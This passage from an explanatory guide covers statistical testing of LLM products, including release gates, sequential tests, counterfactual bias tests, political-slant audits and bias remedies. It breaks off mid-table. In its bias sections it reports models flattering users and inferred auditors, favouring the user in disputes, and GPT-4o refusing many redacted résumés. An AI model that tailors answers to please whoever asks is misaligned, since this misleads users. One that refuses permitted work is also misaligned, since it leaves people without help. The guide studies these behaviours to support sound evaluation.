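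The difference can be large. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, built on Devstral-2, resolved 63.5% of the problems on average. Raising that average to the fifth power predicts that it would resolve only 10% of them five times in a row, but the measured figure was 49.1%. A tester should therefore calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

### Pass, fail or undecided

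A release gate turns such results into a decision. Bhardwaj bases the verdict of pass, fail or "inconclusive" on a confidence interval. An agent that must meet a fixed standard passes if the whole interval for its success rate lies above the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The interval starts at 79% after 50 runs and at 83% after 100, so the verdict is still inconclusive. After 200 runs it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes.

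When comparing a new version with an old one, Bhardwaj counts a drop that is not statistically significant as a pass only if the test was large enough to detect the smallest drop that matters. Otherwise, a team could get any change to pass by testing it on very few cases.

The retailer can apply the same principle to its paired interval, which runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 6.8. If it can tolerate a loss of up to five points, the edit passes on overall accuracy, because the whole interval lies above that limit. If it can tolerate a loss of only two points, the result is inconclusive. The edit would fail only if the whole interval lay below the limit.

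A product usually has several such tests. Under Bhardwaj's gate, one failed test blocks the release, and an undecided test sends the decision to a person. One confirmed failure on a battery-fire case still stops the release, whatever the other verdicts. The retailer should write down all these limits before it sees the results, or staff may choose whichever limit lets the edit through.

### Stopping early

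Collecting more data after an undecided verdict and repeating an ordinary test raises the rate of false alarms. If the retailer checks for a p-value below 0.05 after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as it finds one, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. This happens because an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee holds only when the number of cases is fixed in advance, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

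Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results as they come in. The classic version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares two hypotheses after every run. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the sorter still labels a certain complaint correctly 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%. The retailer accepts a 5% risk of failing a good version and a 10% risk of passing a bad one.

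1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each correct label, multiply the score by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. After each wrong label, multiply it by 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.
3. Stop and pass if the score reaches 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5.
4. Stop and fail if the score falls to 0.05 / 0.90, or about 0.056.

Twenty correct labels in a row are enough to pass, and five wrong ones in a row are enough to fail. By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 80% or 90%, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for the 80% case, but the formula printed with it gives 54.) If the true rate is between 80% and 90%, the average is higher, up to about 80 runs.

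Another approach is to use a confidence sequence, a confidence interval that stays valid however often one checks the results. Hsu and Shekhar construct one through imaginary bets. For every possible value of the model's accuracy, they start with a stake of 1 and bet against that value as results arrive. If the value is correct, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The 95% interval contains the values whose stake has never reached 20. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same kind of limit to control false alarms over any number of checks. A confidence sequence is usually wider than an ordinary interval from the same data.

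*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine trials, each with about 200 test items and ten planned runs per item, it would have cut the planned model calls by 57% to 97%. The scores differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. That may be close enough for measuring one model's ability, but an error of 2.2 points could hide the retailer's two-point gain. The items must also come in random order, because a test that starts with the easy ones could stop too soon.

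Rare events need extra caution because a long run of identical results makes an estimate look more precise than it is. When a model's measured success rate falls below 1%, Pilditch's tool by default multiplies the uncertainty by five, so it keeps sampling. This matters most in safety tests, where one success at a dangerous task may be the most important result.

### Agents with many steps

An agent's results can vary widely between runs of the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.000 in one run of a task and 0.679 in another, although every run began from an identical state. Long tasks can also be expensive to run. Bhardwaj estimates that running each of 50 test tasks 100 times, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every check.

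AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing framework, is designed to get more information from each run. It records whether the agent succeeded and summarises the run in 14 numbers, which describe things such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and whether it recovered from errors. These numbers form the run's "fingerprint", and a statistical test compares the average fingerprint between two sets of runs. The test can detect that an agent has started using a slower series of tools, even if its final answers are still right.

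In Bhardwaj's main comparison, the fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass/fail tests detected none. But every model succeeded in every run, so the pass/fail tests had no drop in success rate to detect. The comparison therefore does not show that such tests miss real regressions, or that the changes the fingerprints detected were harmful. Bhardwaj lists experiments with deliberately introduced regressions as in preparation.

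The reported savings have a similar limit. Sequential testing needed 22 runs instead of 100, but no runs failed, so it always stopped at the same early point. An agent that sometimes fails would need more. The framework also has a free mode that analyses only stored records of earlier runs. This mode can check those records against new rules but, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, it cannot show how a new version behaves until someone runs it. The statistics also assume that runs are independent, which may not hold if the provider reuses stored answers or updates the model during the test.

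AgentAssay's gate also requires the tests to exercise enough of the agent before it allows a release. If an agent has ten tools and the tests use only three, the other seven could be broken without anyone noticing. The team has to choose the minimum itself, since *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* finds no widely accepted standard for when an agent's tests are adequate.

### A minimum test by hand

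Someone who has written instructions for a chatbot but cannot program can still run a basic test with a spreadsheet:

1. Collect 20 typical requests, including a few where a mistake would be serious, and write down what each answer must contain.
2. Send each request three times with the old instructions. Start a fresh session every time and turn off any memory feature, because earlier messages can affect the answer.
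3. Change one thing in the instructions and repeat the 60 sessions.
4. Ask a colleague to hide which answers came from which version, then mark each one as right or wrong.
5. Compare the requests one by one, and repeat any that got worse.

The most useful signal is a request that the chatbot gets right in all three runs with the old version and wrong in all three with the new one. Even if the chatbot had a 50% chance of answering correctly with either version, this would happen only once in 64 tests on average. The three old runs also serve as a small A/A test, since any differences among them are noise.

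This test will usually catch serious damage. If one request in ten triggers a new fault every time it is run, 20 randomly chosen requests have an 88% chance of including at least one such request. If only one in 100 does, the chance is 18%. Three runs can also miss an occasional failure, because a request that goes wrong 10% of the time will still give three right answers 73% of the time. Twenty requests with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and repeating the same requests does not lower that limit much.

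Twenty requests are also too few to show a modest improvement. With one result per request, such as the majority of its three answers, at least six results would have to change, all in the same direction, to give a p-value below 0.05. Noise alone can produce a change nearly that large. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, ran the same prompts twice on 24 cases, and the two runs differed by six cases. The study was trying to measure effects of only two or three cases.

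## How is a prompt tested for bias?

Noise also complicates tests for bias, because a label that changes with the customer's name might have changed anyway. The usual test uses counterfactual pairs, two inputs that are identical except for a feature that should not affect the answer. It is a kind of metamorphic test, and the retailer can run it in five steps:

1. Choose the feature, such as an English or a Spanish name, and write down why it should not affect the label.
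2. Write matched versions of each complaint that differ only in the name, wherever it appears. Use several names for each group, in case one of them has associations of its own.
3. Balance the order. Send the English version first in half the pairs and the Spanish version first in the rest, so that a change in the provider's service during the test affects both equally. If one prompt compares two people, put each of them first equally often.
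4. Run both versions several times. Also rerun one version unchanged, to measure noise.
5. Compare the decisions pair by pair.

Suppose the retailer runs 200 complaints once under each name and records whether the sorter offers a refund. The sorter offers 80 refunds under the English names and 74 under the Spanish ones. The decision differs in 12 pairs, with a refund offered only under the English name in nine and only under the Spanish name in three.

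| Measure | Definition | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of pairs whose two members receive different decisions | 12 / 200 = 6% | Which name does worse |
| Directional gap | Share of pairs favouring one name minus share favouring the other | (9 − 3) / 200 = 3 points | Opposite biases that cancel out |
| Ratio of selection rates | Lower rate of favourable decisions divided by the higher one | 37% / 40% = 0.93 | How many people the difference affects |

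If the sorter favoured English names in complaints about headphones and Spanish names in complaints about kettles, the gap could be zero despite many flips. The ratio depends heavily on how common refunds are. With refund rates of 5% and 2%, the same three-point gap would give a ratio of 0.4. A 1978 US hiring guideline treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. All three measures also ignore the draft replies, which could be colder to one group even when the labels match.

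The 12 flips are weak evidence of bias. McNemar's exact test gives the nine-to-three split a p-value of about 0.15. If rerunning the unchanged complaints flips 5% of the decisions, noise alone would produce about ten flips, so most of the 12 may be unrelated to the names.

Noise changes decisions in both directions, so it raises the flip rate but doesn't shift the gap on average. The gap here is 3 points, plus or minus 3.4. Because noise causes most of the variation, running each version five times would shrink the margin to about 1.9 points. A gap that stayed at 3 points would then be hard to attribute to chance.

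### Which kind of equality?

A sorter can pass the name-swap test and still serve one group much worse. After the two-line edit, the retailer's sorter labelled 92% of the English complaints correctly but only 55% of the Spanish ones. If names didn't affect its labels, swapping them would not reveal this gap. Counterfactual pairs test whether matched inputs get equal treatment. Equal accuracy and equal outcomes across groups are separate goals, and all three goals can conflict.

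Suppose 100 English-speaking and 100 Spanish-speaking customers complain, and the policy entitles 60 of the English speakers to a refund but only 40 of the Spanish speakers, because the groups bought different products. A perfect sorter treats matched complaints alike and is equally accurate for both groups, yet its refund rates are 60% and 40%. To give each group 50 refunds, it would have to refuse ten English speakers who are entitled to a refund and pay ten Spanish speakers who are not. It would also have to base some decisions on the customer's language or something closely linked to it.

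Equal accuracy can mean that two groups have the same error rates or that decisions are equally reliable for both. Suppose 60 of 100 English speakers and 40 of 100 Spanish speakers are entitled to a refund. In both groups, the sorter offers a refund to 90% of entitled customers and, by mistake, to 10% of the others. English speakers then get 58 refunds, of which 54 (93%) are correct. Spanish speakers get 42, of which 36 (86%) are correct. The error rates are equal, but a decision to give a refund is less reliable for Spanish speakers.

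A similar dispute arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that high-risk ratings were about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings can be true when the two groups reoffend at different rates.

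Names used to signal a group can also suggest a person's age, social class, religion or first language, which makes the results harder to interpret. If a model treats "James Smith" better than "Jamal Washington", it may be responding to assumed class as well as race. Using several names per group, chosen to be similar in other respects, reduces this problem. Stating the group outright avoids it but tests a less realistic case, because few customers mention their ethnicity in a complaint. Some of the extra information may be useful for tasks such as offering a reply in Spanish to a customer with a Spanish name, but it is not a reasonable basis for refusing a refund.

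### Names, prestige and phrasing

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, compared names with two other features that might sway a decision. They wrote pairs of short cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending, healthcare and criminal justice, and tested 11 models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some pairs, the cases differed in a person's name or stated group. In others, the same opinion came from a more or less prestigious source, such as a "strong buy" rating for a company from either JP Morgan's top analyst or a retail investor's blog. A third set worded the same fact differently, for example as 95% of patients surviving or 5% dying.

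| Field | Name or group | Prestige of source | Phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Content moderation | 4.7% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Criminal justice | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Customer service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Average of all ten fields | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

On average, a source's prestige flipped decisions more than twice as often as demographic details did. Finance accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the averages would be 3.9% for prestige, 3.3% for phrasing and 1.9% for names and groups. Each model judged only ten pairs per combination of field and feature, so the rates for single fields are rough. For example, the 95% interval for prestige in finance runs from 15.7% to 31.5%.

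Basu and Chakraborty estimated noise with 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and about 5% of these flipped. The average flip rate for prestige is barely above that level, and every field's rate for names and groups is below it. These results do not rule out demographic bias, because a baseline shared by all the models could hide a small, consistent bias in a model with less noise. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, flipped on only 1.3% of all its pairs, so its own noise must be well below 5%. A tester should measure noise on the model in use and check whether the flips tend to go in one direction.

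Invented cases may also understate bias. Changing the name or race flipped 7.5% of GPT-5.2's decisions on 200 pairs built from real COMPAS records, compared with 2% on the invented cases, which covered all ten fields.

A flip counts as bias only if the changed feature is irrelevant to the decision. The two ways of stating a survival rate contain the same information, so a change of decision is hard to defend. But a careful investor might reasonably trust a leading analyst more than an anonymous blog. Prestige is a poor substitute for evidence, but it can be relevant, so the team has to decide whether it is before counting flips.

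### The same description in two places

Many products give the model information about the user, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, examined whether the location matters. They tested six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with descriptions of 50 kinds of people, such as a socialist, a Christian or a person with a chronic illness. They put each description either in the system prompt, as a statement about who the model was talking to, or at the start of the user's message, after the words "I am".

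In one experiment, each model wrote 200 words about every group for every kind of user, and a program rated how negative the text was. For each group, the researchers measured the gap between the highest and lowest ratings across kinds of user. In five of the six models, this gap was wider when the user was described in the system prompt rather than in the user's message, and the difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally, as drawing on ideas from left and right, when the user's message did.

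The other experiment used 40 decisions about scarce resources. In one, the model ranked four patients waiting for an organ transplant. The researchers compared each ranking with the one the model gave when it knew nothing about the user, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1. Four patients form six pairs, so if two neighbours in the ranking swap places, τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Five of the six models moved further from their original rankings when the description was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. When the user was Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients between the two conditions. It also answered in an imitation of African American speech in the system-prompt version.

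However, the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", an instruction that was missing from the user's message. That instruction alone could explain much of the slant. Some of the differences may also be noise, even though the temperature was zero. It is safest for a deployer to test the description in the place and wording that the product uses. If the retailer's software adds a customer profile to the system prompt, swapping names only in the complaint would miss any effect of the profile.

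### Political slant

Tests of political slant often pair a request to argue for a policy with a request to argue against it. The two answers should differ, so a program cannot test for bias by checking whether they match. A judge has to decide whether the model helped both sides equally well.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the judge and applied three criteria:

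- Even-handedness: both answers are helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives: the answer acknowledges counterarguments.
- Refusals: the model declines the request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their public system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic notes that a system prompt can noticeably change the result.

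OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses roughly 500 questions on 100 topics. The questions on each topic are worded in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 judges each answer separately for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side only, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any sign of political bias. Most of those answers aren't about politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model handles political questions.

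Both companies used their own models as judges. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness verdicts, while human markers in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked.

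Outside researchers later ran into the same problem when they applied Anthropic's criteria to answers from 11 models in 16 languages (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026, *Clash of Languages*). On the same 2,419 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash judged 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini 97.2%. The researchers examined 12 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini in 11, mostly because GPT-5.4-mini had accepted any answer with enough content, even if the answer argued against the position it was supposed to defend. A third judge, Cohere's Command A, rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two judges did. Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference for their own answers.

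The judges did agree on which topics had the most problems. In the full set of 12,318 pairs, Gemini marked 14.5% as uneven, and every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. The ranking of topics therefore seems more dependable than an overall percentage, which depends heavily on the judge.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on Anthropic's pairs and on its own pairs, which match subjects such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. Its "sentiment consistency" score falls when the two answers differ in framing, for example when only one contains caveats. Its "helpfulness consistency" score is the average helpfulness of the individual answers, so despite its name it does not measure whether the two sides get equal help.

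| Model | Anthropic's pairs | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

A model can score 90% on one published test and 38% on another. The stricter test detects real differences. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam. But the paired subjects are not true counterfactuals. Obama and Reagan, for instance, did different things, so accurate accounts of them need not be equally critical. Grok's 53% is also far below the 96% that Anthropic reported for Grok 4, but this does not establish that Grok became more partisan, because the model version changed and the setup may have differed too.

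A model's answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 US opinion survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

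Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models usually assume an unidentified questioner is a researcher who expects left-leaning answers. When asked to guess which answer the questioner wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. But a model's account of its reasons is weak evidence, and a model could both lean left by default and adapt to its users. Either way, a single score from anonymous questions does not predict the answers a user with known views will get.

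The effect may be much smaller when the model has to infer those views. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions shortly before the 2026 midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The difference between the two answers without memory measured ordinary variation (an A/A test). Turning memory on increased the difference in slant by about 0.1 points beyond that variation on a seven-point scale, and answers moved slightly towards the user's own party. These results are preliminary, but the design shows how to separate a small bias from ordinary variation.

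### What US agencies can request

In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memorandum M-26-04). It requires federal agencies to write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into new contracts for language models. National security systems are exempt.

Agencies must request four things from a vendor: a policy on acceptable use, documentation of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. If an agency decides that it needs more, it may also request:

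- system prompts, especially instructions on what to do when information is incomplete or disputed;
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias evaluations, such as tests with pairs of political prompts;
- details of any system prompts, filters or fine-tuning that a reseller has added to another company's model.

An agency could therefore comply with the memorandum without requesting system prompts or bias evaluations, even though the system prompt can change a model's score.

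In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticises the government for relying on tests run by the companies that profit from the results. Vendors can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and the memorandum does not require an independent evaluation. Hickok also objects to the rule that agencies should amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", because most large providers already had contracts.

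The disagreements between judges support the call for outside tests, but they also show that two outside testers could give the same model very different scores. An agency that receives a score of 95% needs the prompts, the judge's instructions, the exact configuration and the noise rate to interpret it.

Individual agencies can demand more than the minimum. A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to test for ideological and demographic bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and to provide a summary on request. Contractors must also disclose system prompts on request and give notice before changes likely to affect neutrality. If the government finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense.

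## What reduces a bias once it has been found?

If the retailer's sorter offers fewer refunds when complaints carry Spanish names, the retailer can instruct the model to ignore names, or it can remove them before the model receives the complaints. If it runs the model on its own machines, it can also alter the model's internal calculations. An instruction is the easiest of the three to apply, but it has the weakest record of reducing bias.

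### Telling the model not to discriminate

Early studies found that a sentence or two asking a model to disregard race and gender removed most of the measured bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this holds for more realistic prompts. They gave models up to 120 real résumés for IT jobs, varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles.

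When the prompt contained little else, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about two percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to more than 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Black candidates had higher interview rates than white candidates, and women had higher rates than men, usually by a smaller margin. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

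The gap also depended on the wording of the instruction. Mistral's gap was 4 points with an instruction that forbade discrimination in either direction and warned of legal consequences, but 15 points with an instruction to check for hidden assumptions. All the reported results include some instruction, so they show how much bias remained but not how much the instructions removed.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without anti-bias instructions. It used two versions of each of 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023. Both versions had the same income, loan and debts, but one placed the applicant in a neighbourhood with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, and the other in a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The prompt gave the percentage of minority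 residents and never mentioned the applicant's race. Four small open models judged both versions with no anti-bias instruction and with each of three such instructions, making 267,936 decisions. The table shows how many percentage points higher the denial rate was for the minority neighbourhood.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
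| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey equal-credit law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Disregard the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Telling Llama-3.1-8B to disregard the neighbourhood more than halved its gap, while giving it the role of an examiner widened the gap. No wording narrowed the gap in all four models.

The instructions also changed the reasons for denial, which the models chose from a standard list of nine. Agarwal and colleagues compared these reasons for applications that a model had denied in both versions. Without an instruction, models cited "Other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and ethnic group. The instruction to obey equal-credit law raised this to 35. An applicant who is told "Other" rather than "insufficient cash" has nothing specific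 to correct or dispute.

The instruction to disregard the neighbourhood narrowed the gap in denials the most, lowering the count to 15. But it also introduced a new gap in the reasons. Under this instruction, Llama-3.1-8B cited credit history more often for the minority neighbourhood in 10 of its 15 combinations, although it had not done so before and the prompt contained no credit information.

These models are much smaller than the ones a large lender would probably use. The researchers also used a different chat format from the one most of the models were trained on, which may have changed how strongly the models followed the anti-bias instructions in the system prompt.

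Instructions have failed with larger models too. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 60 Japanese-style résumés under 12 pairs of male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to completely disregard the name and gender reduced the difference to 0.14, which was not a statistically significant change. They tested only one wording of the instruction.

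*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested whether adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion to the prompt, asking for reasons, or doing both would reduce gender bias in hiring. Seven models from 2023 and 2024 assessed 120 résumés from 24 fields, answering separate questions about whether to hire the candidate, how qualified they were and what to pay them. Without either remedy, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, yet most of the models offered women less pay. Neither remedy worked consistently. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire candidates overall, depending on the rest of the prompt.

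The study scores bias as one minus the p-value of a test for gender differences. This score measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference, so small changes in it mean little. Some changes were too large to dismiss. For example, GPT-3.5's hiring decisions showed no clear difference by candidates' pronouns until the researchers added the diversity statement, which produced a very clear one.

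### Removing the feature from the input

In the mortgage study, the two versions of each application differed only in two lines about the neighbourhood. A lender could delete those lines, which would make the prompts identical. This remedy, called redaction, does not depend on the model following an instruction.

Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program to replace every candidate's name with a placeholder, and the advantage for women almost disappeared. This was inevitable because the male and female versions were now identical. Two runs on the same text at temperature zero still gave different scores 17% of the time, so a tester could easily mistake noise for leftover bias. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the redacted résumés. The researchers blame the model's safety filter but did not try another placeholder.

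Redaction is less reliable when other details reveal the group. If the retailer deletes a customer's name from a complaint written in Spanish, the language can still reveal the customer's group. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership in a college's alumni network. Models preferred candidates from two historically Black colleges to candidates from two mostly white ones by up to 7.6 points on average. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so race may not explain the whole gap.

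*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used 100 nameless résumés written for jobs in Singapore, with 40 variants of each that added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. The models checked could identify the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese or white male associations tended to do best, and those with Malay or Indian associations worst. When models compared each variant with the plain résumé, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.5 points.

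Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, but deleting that field may not hide it, because other details can reveal it too. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept the listed language the same in 620 Australian résumés and varied only the text about interests and community activities. Nine open models still identified the intended group 76% of the time. When the clues were faint, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

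But this knowledge barely affected the models' assessments. Any common difference in scores between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. The two studies used different models, groups and clues, which may explain why they disagree. Chen and Xiao's candidates were also so well qualified that most models shortlisted everyone, which made any bias hard to detect. A deployer therefore has to test a model's decisions to find out whether the remaining clues matter, because checking whether the model can guess the group won't show this.

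How a test asks for those decisions also matters. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, minority candidates appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo ones, but the models had mostly chosen whichever résumé came first. When the models were allowed to declare a tie, seven of the nine rated at least 94% of the pairs equal. A team that relied on the forced choice could have tried to fix a bias that its own test had created.

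### Asking a copy that does not know

Telling a model to imagine that it does not know a person's race might seem equivalent to redaction. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that it is not. From an earlier dataset they adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Combining each decision with two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender. The researchers called the answers to these prompts blind and measured how far the other answers departed from them, using log-odds:

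log-odds = ln[p(yes) / p(no)]

A change of 1.34 in the log-odds would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%. The table gives the average distance from the blind answer, so lower is better.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The same, told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| The same, told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
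| The same, asked what it would decide if it didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full text, then a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every remedy in the table moved the answers further from the blind ones, even though some reduced the average differences between groups. One reason is that the instructions often made the models more likely to say yes to everyone, which a comparison of groups alone would miss. Some shifts in log-odds don't change a decision, though, because they only make a likely "yes" nearly certain.

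A model asked to answer as if it didn't know a person's race and gender still has both in its input, so it has to predict what it would have answered without them. A fresh copy of the model that receives only the redacted text can answer directly. Christian and Mazor gave models a tool for consulting such a copy, but the models used it unreliably. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool only 24% of the time, and a third of its messages to the copy still contained "he" or "she".

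The researchers therefore redacted the prompts themselves and showed each model the answer its copy gave to the redacted version. The models mostly adopted that answer. Their final answers were closer to the blind answers than with any other remedy, and no longer significantly favoured any race or gender.

This worked less well for favouritism towards the user. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up, each with both sides' accounts. They varied which account was the user's and which came first, which made 240 prompts. Qwen favoured the user in every dispute, and GPT-4.1 did so on average. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be biased in the user's favour made it significantly favour the other person.

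When the models saw the answer of a copy that did not know which side was the user's, the favouritism shrank but did not disappear. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83% of the time when it supported the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor describe overriding the copy's answer as knowing favouritism, but they observed only that the models did so more often when the answer went against the user, which does not establish intent.

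A deployer can avoid overrides by using the blind answer as the decision. The retailer's program could remove the customer's name, ask the model for a label, and then pass that label and the name to a second request that only writes the reply. This requires an extra request, and it works only if the redacted complaint still contains all the information needed for the decision.

### Changing internal activations

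If the model can infer a group from many small clues, an alternative to deleting them all is to change how the model represents the group. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. Karvonen and Marks used the following procedure to neutralise the part associated with race, and did the same for gender:

1. Run the model on many texts that signal a Black or a white person. At each layer, average the activations for each group.
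2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, a list showing how each number tends to differ between the groups. Divide each entry by the standard deviation of that activation, then scale the whole list to length 1. Call it u.
3. Calculate how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model is in use, move every activation v to that midpoint along u and leave the rest of it unchanged:

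v(new) = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u, the position of v along u, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose an activation has two numbers, v = (5, 2.5), with u = (0.6, 0.8) and midpoint b = 3. Then v·u = 3 + 2 = 5, which is 2 above the midpoint. The new activation is (5, 2.5) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 0.9), whose position along u is 3. After the change, every activation has the same position along u, whichever group the text suggests.

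The researchers used short invented scenarios to find the directions, which they then applied to real résumés. Averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, the remaining gaps in four open models were usually below one point and always below 2.5. The method also reduced the bias from college membership, even though the scenarios had signalled race in other ways. Individual results were less consistent, and under one instruction the gender gap of Gemma-3 12B grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points.

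General ability declined only slightly in most models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the scores of Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B fell by less than half a point, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 points and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. The share of candidates accepted changed more. The table shows interview rates with Meta's description in the prompt, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
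|---|---|---|---|---|
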